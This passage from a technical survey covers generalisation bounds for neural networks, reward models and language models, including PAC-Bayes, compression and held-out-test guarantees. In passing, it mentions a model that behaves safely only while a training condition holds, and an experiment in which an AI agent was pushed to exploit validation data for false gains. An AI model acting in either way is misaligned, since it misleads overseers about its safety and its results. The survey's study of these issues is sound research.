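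The first two correlations are negative because larger networks tended to have smaller gaps. The spectral bound is of the type that grew with the sample size on MNIST, and it got the order wrong more often than right.

Sharpness measures are less reliable than their average result suggests. *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization* (2020) examined 24 measures derived from those of Jiang and colleagues in each experimental setting separately. Every measure always predicted the wrong direction of change in at least one setting.

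Gastpar, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found*, prove that some of this failure is unavoidable. Suppose a class can label d points in every possible way, and the training set contains at most d/2 of them. Any estimate of the population risk that depends only on the training set, the learned rule and the class must be the same for two training methods that return the same rule from the same data. One method may always return this rule, which happens to be correct, so its risk is 0. The other may pick at random among all rules that fit the data, so it is wrong on about half of the unseen points and its risk is about 1/4 or more. The estimate is therefore off by about 1/8 or more for at least one of them.

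For the linear score with 4,096 features, this theorem applies only up to 2,048 comparisons, but it applies to much larger datasets if training adjusts the whole network. An estimate that also uses the training method can avoid this limit, but Gastpar and colleagues prove a second one. If a method learns some tasks well in a sufficiently rich class, no estimate of its risk can be accurate for every distribution. They acknowledge that a bound may not need to be accurate for every distribution, and recommend stating which distributions or training methods it is meant for. Their theorems don't rule out measuring one rule's risk directly on held-out data.

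### Why a small class isn't enough

Even a tight bound on the gap between training and population risk wouldn't explain why networks reach a low risk. A small class ensures that the two risks are close, but both may be high. Ebtekar and colleagues use this as their central argument that classical theory can't explain general-purpose AI models.

In their example, we want to learn a function from the numbers 0 to 18 to the same numbers, and have seen that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Two candidates are

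$$f_1(x)=x\qquad\text{and}\qquad f_2(x)=x+(x-4)(x-8)(x-11)\pmod{19}.$$

Both fit the data, but f₁ predicts 0 at x = 0 and f₂ predicts 9. f₁ belongs to the class a₁x + a₀ and f₂ to the class x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀, each of which has 19² = 361 members. The union bound gives the same guarantee for either class if we fix it in advance, and it gives us no reason to expect the first class to contain the true function.

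Rademacher complexity doesn't distinguish them either. Adding the same function to every rule in a class leaves the complexity unchanged, just as subtracting a fixed vector did in the centred form of Massart's lemma. So for linear scores, the set of weight vectors within distance 1 of a fixed w₀ has the same complexity whether w₀ is zero or has length 1,000. The norm bounds appear to be tighter for short vectors only because they measure length from zero.

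A similar result holds for yes-or-no rules. Suppose we take all linear scores on the 4,096 features but reverse their order whenever the prompt has an odd number of letters. This changes each loss on those prompts from ℓ to 1 − ℓ, which leaves the complexity unchanged. The bound on the gap is still 0.60, although nobody would expect this class to contain a good reward model.

Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience with earlier tasks cannot by itself justify the ordinary class, because learning which classes suit new tasks is itself a learning problem, to which the same counting applies. Some preference must therefore come before all data. They propose Solomonoff induction, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. If a predictor has weight v in such a mixture, the mixture's total logarithmic loss exceeds that predictor's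 by at most log₂(1/v) bits on any sequence. For a weight of 1/1,024, the excess is at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is.

Which programs are short depends on the programming language. Ebtekar and colleagues therefore let the programs read all the information q already available to the learner. Their main theorem states that, up to a constant, the mixture's loss on data x exceeds that of another program p by at most the information p contains about x beyond q. So p can do much better than the mixture only if someone has built extra knowledge of the answers into it.

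This addresses the choice of class, but it doesn't replace a generalisation bound. No computer can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, and the theorem covers only logarithmic loss. For 0/1 loss, Ebtekar and colleagues describe a sequence on which the method gets every prediction wrong, while either always predicting 0 or always predicting 1 would be right at least half the time. They also regard the evidence that neural networks favour short programs as preliminary. They cite a result showing that a wide network with random weights is disproportionately likely to compute a function that a narrow network could also compute. It is still unknown whether this extends to short programs and to networks trained in the usual way.

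### Reward models and shifted data

Recent theorems about learning from human preferences avoid some of these problems by assuming a simpler model. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) proves a margin bound for linear rewards in which each comparison i has its own margin mᵢ. The complexity term is

$$\frac{2\Lambda R}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^n\frac1{m_i^2}} ,$$

where Λ limits the length of w and R the length of the feature differences. If all margins equal ρ, this is the earlier norm term, 2ΛR/(ρ√n). The paper presents the theorem as intuition for its experiments, not as a guarantee for the trained model. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF* (2026) also assumes a linear reward. It proves that a language model optimised against the learned reward comes within order 1/√n of the best result, regardless of the number of features, provided the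 data cover the relevant features well enough. The bound in *VRM* is a PAC-Bayes bound on the share of misordered pairs. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) covers training against a fixed reward function, so it doesn't have to account for errors in a learned one.

A bound based on training data alone can't cover an arbitrary change of distribution. The Rademacher theorem assumes that new lists come from the training distribution, and no proof can remove this assumption, because two tasks may agree on every list that could occur in training and disagree on all others. The training data then can't determine which task is the real one. Ebtekar and colleagues give a safety example in which some condition always holds in training but not afterwards. Training on safe answers is then equally consistent with a model that is always safe and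 one that is safe while the condition holds but dangerous otherwise.

Optimising a language model against a learned score causes such a change, because it favours answers that the score overrates. Suppose a reward model is right about all answers except one in a thousand, which are bad but get the highest possible score. If we compare two random answers, the reward model misorders them about 0.2 percent of the time. But if we generate 1,000 answers and keep the one with the highest score, we get a bad answer 63 percent of the time. We couldn't predict this from the 0.2 percent error rate, even if we knew that rate exactly.

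Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound the damage with an extra assumption about how far the distribution moves. Let g(x, y) be the ratio of the new probability of prompt x and answer y to their probability in the reward model's training data. Let e(x, y) be the error in the learned reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$|\mathbb E_{\text{new}}[e]|=|\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[g\,e]|\le\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[g^2]}\;\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\text{train}}[e^2]} .$$

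The first factor measures the shift in distribution and is 1 if there is none. For picking the best of N answers, it is at most N/√(2N − 1), or 22.4 for N = 1,000. In the example, rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the bad answers have an error of 1, so the second factor is √0.001 = 0.032. The product of the two factors bounds the average error at 0.71, close to the actual 0.63.

This bound is harder to use in practice. The second factor requires the true rewards, which pairwise judgements don't usually reveal. The first factor can be very large even when training includes the usual penalty for moving away from the original model. That penalty limits the average logarithm of the probability ratio under the new distribution, while the bound depends on the average ratio itself. If the optimised model writes answers that could never have occurred in the reward model's training data, the ratio is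 undefined and the theorem gives no bound.

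## Which guarantees give usable numbers for large models?

A held-out test gives the best numerical guarantee for a large model. With 10,000 fresh lists, it measures the population risk to within about 0.014, however many weights the model has. Bounds computed from the training data alone can be informative only if the trained model has a short description. For language models, most of these bounds apply to a compressed version of the model and cover its next-token predictions, not its ability to rank.

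### Held-out lists

The linear reward model in the previous section had a bound of 0.60 on its gap after training on 100,000 comparisons. If we had held back 10,000 of these and trained on the other 90,000, Hoeffding's inequality would have given us the population risk to within 0.014, with 95 percent confidence.

For a rule that makes few errors, Chernoff's bound gives a narrower interval. Let q be the error rate on the held-out lists and p the population error rate, and define

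$$\mathrm{kl}(q\,\|\,p)=q\ln\frac qp+(1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}.$$

With probability at least 1 − δ, this quantity is at most ln(2/δ)/n. *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks* (Dziugaite and Roy, 2017) applied the bound to networks that misclassified under 2 percent of 10,000 test images. The upper limits were only 0.5 percentage points above the measured error rates.

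The guarantee weakens when developers use the same held-out set to choose between models. The union bound covers this choice when the models are fixed in advance, but developers usually look at one model's score before they design the next.

Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, solve this by limiting the feedback. An AI agent submits up to 50 models and learns only whether each one beats the best so far, so its next model depends on the held-out set only through these yes-or-no answers. The first model always counts as an improvement, so the model at the j-th improvement is one of at most $\binom{49}{j-1}$ possibilities. With 5,000 held-out examples, a union bound over these possibilities limits the error to 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement and 4.7 at the seventh. On eight tasks, including a reward model trained on 160,000 human comparisons,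 agents with this feedback did at least as well as agents that saw the full scores.

A held-out test doesn't explain why a model generalises, and it can't predict how many lists the next model will need.

### Weighting rules instead of counting them

The earlier union bound gave each of M rules an equal share δ/M of the total failure probability. We can also divide δ unequally. Before seeing the data, assign each rule h a weight P(h) so that the weights add up to at most 1, and give rule h the share δP(h). By the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality, its gap is ε or more with probability at most exp(−2nε²). Setting this equal to δP(h) and solving for ε shows that, with probability at least 1 − δ, all rules together satisfy

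$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/P(h))+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

Equal weights of 1/M give the old formula with ln M.

One way to choose the weights is to describe every rule by a string of bits, such that no rule's string is the beginning of another's. If we toss a fair coin repeatedly, the tosses begin with a given string of K bits with probability 2^(−K). They can't begin with the strings of two different rules, so these probabilities add up to at most 1. Using them as weights gives every rule with a K-bit description the bound

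$$R(h)\le\hat R(h)+\sqrt{\frac{K\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

The table applies this to the linear reward model with 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons.

| Format of the weights | Bits K | Bound on the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 32 bits each | 131,072 | 0.67 |
| 2 bits each | 8,192 | 0.17 |
| 1 bit each | 4,096 | 0.12 |
| 50 non-zero weights of 8 bits each | about 800 | 0.05 |

Two more bits are enough to identify which format a string uses, so one guarantee covers all four rows and the numbers barely change. The class still contains every vector of 32-bit weights, but a rule with a shorter description has a smaller bound. If we round the weights to shorten the description, we must measure the empirical risk after rounding. The proof needs no ghost sample because the code, unlike the cells of weight space, doesn't depend on the training lists.

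A description can be short because its reader already knows a lot. In another experiment by Bertran and colleagues, one agent used validation scores to search for a good model. A second agent rebuilt that model from the training data and a prompt of at most 32 tokens (words or parts of words). The rebuilt models largely matched the originals. But when the researchers encouraged the first agent to exploit the validation data, the rebuilt models did not reproduce its false gains.

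### The PAC-Bayes theorem

Under a continuous prior, every single weight vector has probability zero, so the weighted bound is infinite. A PAC-Bayes bound instead limits the average risk of a rule drawn at random from a distribution Q. We fix a prior distribution P before the data arrive, but Q may depend on the data in any way. Write R(Q) and R̂(Q) for the average population and empirical risks of rules drawn from Q. In the version stated by Ralaivola, Szafranski and Stempfel (2009), in *Chromatic PAC-Bayes Bounds for Non-IID Data*, with probability at least 1 − δ, all distributions Q satisfy

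$$\mathrm{kl}\big(\hat R(Q)\,\|\,R(Q)\big)\le\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)+\ln\frac{n+1}{\delta}}{n},\qquad \mathrm{KL}(Q\|P)=\mathbb E_{h\sim Q}\ln\frac{Q(h)}{P(h)} .$$

Since kl(q‖p) is at least 2(p − q)², the gap is at most the square root of half the right-hand side.

The proof uses the fact that, for any function f of the rule, the average of f under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f]. We set f(h) = n·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)). For a fixed rule with 0/1 losses, the expectation of e^f over training sets is a sum of n + 1 binomial probabilities, so it is at most n + 1. By Markov's inequality, E_P[e^f] is then at most (n + 1)/δ with probability at least 1 − δ. Since kl is convex, its value at the average risks under Q is at most its average value under Q.

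If Q puts all its probability on one rule h, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/P(h)), as in the weighted union bound. If Q is the prior restricted to a region of prior probability v, KL(Q‖P) is ln(1/v). The bound is therefore small if the weights in a large region around the trained weights work about equally well.

One such region is a cell of weight space, in which all vectors have the same empirical risk. In the worked example with 10,000 lists and 10 features, there are at most e^118 cells. The theorem, which also holds for losses between 0 and 1, limits the gap to 0.08 for a cell of average prior probability. The invalid union bound over cells gave the same number, which is valid here because it applies to a random vector from the cell rather than to every vector in it. In the earlier example with a million queries, the trained rule failed on every unseen query, but a random vector from its cell gets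 about half of them right.

### The first informative bounds for neural networks

Dziugaite and Roy used this theorem to compute bounds for networks with many more weights than training examples. They trained networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights to tell handwritten digits 0–4 from 5–9, using 55,000 images. They then added Gaussian noise to each weight and adjusted the weights and noise levels to minimise the bound. The prior was also Gaussian, centred on the random initial weights.

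The bounds on the error rate were between 16 and 22 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The noisy networks' test errors were about 3 percent. For a network with 471,000 weights, KL(Q‖P) was 5,144 nats, or about 7,400 bits (one nat is 1.44 bits). That is about 0.016 bits per weight.

### Language models

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its usual loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual token, has no upper limit. *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models* (Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) limits the loss by mixing the predictions with a small share α of uniform guessing. With V possible tokens, the loss is then at most log₂(V/α) bits. We multiply the square-root term by the range of the loss and otherwise leave the bound unchanged.

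The researchers treated whole documents as the independent examples. Language models typically have far more weights than there are training documents, so only extreme compression gave an informative bound. The researchers trained GPT-2-style models in which a short vector determined every change from the random starting weights, then rounded and encoded that vector. The compressed model often wrote ungrammatical text and needed 10.53 bits per token on validation text. An ordinary model of the same size needed only 4.35, but its bound was 70.8 bits, far above the 15.6 bits that random guessing would need.

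In *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* (2024), Lotfi, Kuang and colleagues used tokens as the examples. Tokens in a text aren't independent, but a token's loss minus its expected loss given the preceding text has mean zero, so a martingale inequality applies. Datasets contain billions of tokens, so the bounds could cover models trained normally whose weights were then rounded.

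| Model | Data for the bound | Bound, bits per token | Bound on wrong top predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style, 124 million weights, trained in compressed form | OpenWebText, as documents | 12.1 | 96% |
| GPT-2, 124 million weights, rounded | OpenWebText, 9 billion tokens | 7.6 | 75% |
| LLaMA2, 7 billion weights, 2 bits each | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | 4.3 | 48% |
| LLaMA2, 70 billion weights, 2 bits each | Amber, 1.2 trillion tokens | 6.4 | 58% |

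The token bounds are weaker than they look, because they don't cover new contexts. They limit only the average loss we would see if we kept each context in the data and drew its next token again.

The model with 70 billion weights predicts text better than the one with 7 billion but has a worse bound. At 2 bits per weight, its description adds about 0.20 to the bound on how often the top prediction is wrong, compared with 0.06 for the smaller model.

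In practice, developers often train larger models on more data. In *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025) study models trained on about 20 tokens per weight, roughly the best ratio for a fixed computing budget. With b bits per weight, describing the model takes C = b ln 2/20 nats per training token, whatever the model's size. Their inequality accounts for variation in the loss, so its main term is C ln V, where V is the number of possible tokens, instead of a multiple of √C. For b = 3 and V = 50,000, they estimate a gap of at most 1.8 nats per token. The training loss is about 2 nats, and guessing uniformly at random gives a loss of about 11. For the Pythia family of models, rounded to 4 bits, the bounds improved with size because both the variation in the loss and the rounding error shrank.

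Rounding still uses a fixed number of bits per weight, even if training has stored little information in the weights. Qiu, Finzi and colleagues (2026), in *Requential Coding*, encode the training process rather than the weights. A student model generates candidate batches of text using a known random seed. A teacher trained on real data selects one batch so that the selected text follows the teacher's distribution, and the student trains on it. The description records only the index of each selected batch, which takes few bits when the two models' distributions are close. Anyone with the seed and these indices can repeat the student's training without the teacher.

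For compute-optimal models, the description takes about 1 bit per weight. Qiu and colleagues obtain bounds for models with billions of weights that are better than 4-bit rounding could give even if the rounding caused no error. In Finzi and colleagues' example, using 1 bit per weight instead of 3 and removing the rounding error would lower the 1.8 nats to about 0.7. However, the guarantee covers the student, not the teacher that learned from real data.

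*Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) measures complexity by the features active inside a model instead of its weights. With 200,000 calibration samples, its bound for Gemma-2B is 13.6 bits, compared with 18.0 for guessing. Its bound for GPT-2 small is 14.8 bits, compared with 15.6 for guessing, but becomes vacuous with 32,000 samples.

### Adapters

Fine-tuning starts from a base model that we can fix in advance, so we only need to describe the change in its weights. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) restricts the change in each weight matrix to a product of two thin matrices, called an adapter. The description of an adapter can still be too long to give a useful bound. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, the simplest LoRA adapter for a model with 4 billion weights gives a vacuous bound.

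The paper's solution is to train a large adapter first, then train a tiny one to imitate it. The tiny adapter's weights take only five different values. The bound depends only on the final model's description and performance, so the large adapter doesn't count towards it. The model's answers are random, so the proof treats the random numbers used to generate them as part of the data, much as Ghoshal and Honorio did with the noise in their scores.

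The tests covered mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with between 439,000 and 2.5 million prompts each. The guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the base model's accuracy. With the 456,285 mathematics prompts and 64 answers per prompt, a 5,000-bit description lowers the guarantee by about 7 points. Holding back 4,096 of those prompts (less than 1 percent) for testing would have limited the error to about 2 points.

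*Sharp Generalization Bounds for Foundation Models with Asymmetric Randomized Low-Rank Adapters* (Kratsios, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) instead bounds the generalisation gap for all adapters of a given rank at once, when one of the two adapter matrices is random and frozen. The bound scales like √(r/n) for rank r and n examples, but its constants are large. The main term is 24√(qA/n), where q is the number of trainable weights and A grows with the number of layers. Even if A were 1, this term would fall below 1 only with more than 576 examples per trainable weight.

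### Ranking and reward models

PAC-Bayes bounds suit linear scoring rules well. If the posterior Q adds independent Gaussian noise with variance 1 to every weight, and the prior P is the same noise centred at zero, then KL(Q‖P) is ‖w‖²/2 regardless of the number of features. Ralaivola and colleagues prove a version for comparisons that share items, in which the number of independent comparisons in a group replaces n.

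In the earlier example with 100 positives and 10,000 negatives, this number is 100. If ‖w‖² is 40 and the noisy rule has an empirical AUC of 0.95, the theorem guarantees an AUC of about 0.64 on new items, while counting ordering patterns guaranteed only 0.07.

The description-length bound also applies to a large reward model. An adapter with a 5,000-bit description, trained on 100,000 independent comparisons, has a gap of at most 0.13. If the comparisons share prompts, the bound uses the number of prompts instead of 100,000. The bound is useful only if the adapter also orders the training comparisons well, which may be hard with so few bits.

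The PAC-Bayes bound in *VRM* concerns a reward model that infers hidden variables, such as the importance of safety for a given prompt. The bound's KL term sums a contribution from every training comparison. If the average contribution stays at 0.5 nats, the bound on the gap stays at about 0.5 or more, however many comparisons there are. The term also includes no contribution from the network's weights, although training fits them to the same comparisons.

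Tang and colleagues prove a theorem about optimising a language model against a learned reward, and extend it to models chosen after seeing the evaluation prompts. The extension adds KL(Q‖P) to the sampling terms. Compression alone can't make the bound small, because the error from distribution shift remains.

### How much depends on the prior

A prior is useful only if it gives high probability to rules that turn out to work. Suppose we choose a 20-token prompt for a language model by testing prompts on 1,000 examples. If all 20-token strings from a vocabulary of 50,000 are equally probable under the prior, the gap is at most 0.33. If the prior is instead a language model that gives the chosen prompt a probability of e^(−60), the bound falls to 0.18. With 100 examples, the bounds are 1.05 and 0.56. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) uses informative priors for this reason.

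*How good is PAC-Bayes at explaining generalisation?* (2025) proves that many PAC-Bayes bounds depend only on how the prior distributes probability over values of the empirical risk. A tight bound therefore requires a prior that gives enough probability to rules with low risk. With a large dataset, this probability can be very small. For 100,000 comparisons, a region with a prior probability of e^(−2,000) adds only about 0.1 to the bound.

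The prior must also be independent of the data. If the base model's training text contained the fine-tuning problems and their answers, the adapter bound would no longer be guaranteed. The same is true of a bound computed on a held-out set if its answers were in that text.

### Whether a good bound explains generalisation

Unlike Rademacher complexity, these bounds distinguish true labels from random ones. Dziugaite and Roy's bound was between 0.16 and 0.22 for networks trained on true labels, but above 1 for a network trained on random labels. The bounds for language models also reflect more than word frequencies. The GPT-2 bound of 7.6 bits is well below the 10.5 bits that Lotfi and colleagues obtained for the best simple model based on only the preceding word or two.

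A bound shows that a short description of the model exists, but it doesn't explain why training finds a model that has one. Finzi and colleagues acknowledge this limitation in their own results. They can estimate from the training curve how much information a model has absorbed, but they can't explain why the curve has that shape. The size of a bound also depends on the compression method. The same GPT-2 architecture has a bound of 12.1 bits with one method and 7.6 with another, partly because the second bound gives the weaker guarantee about contexts from the data.
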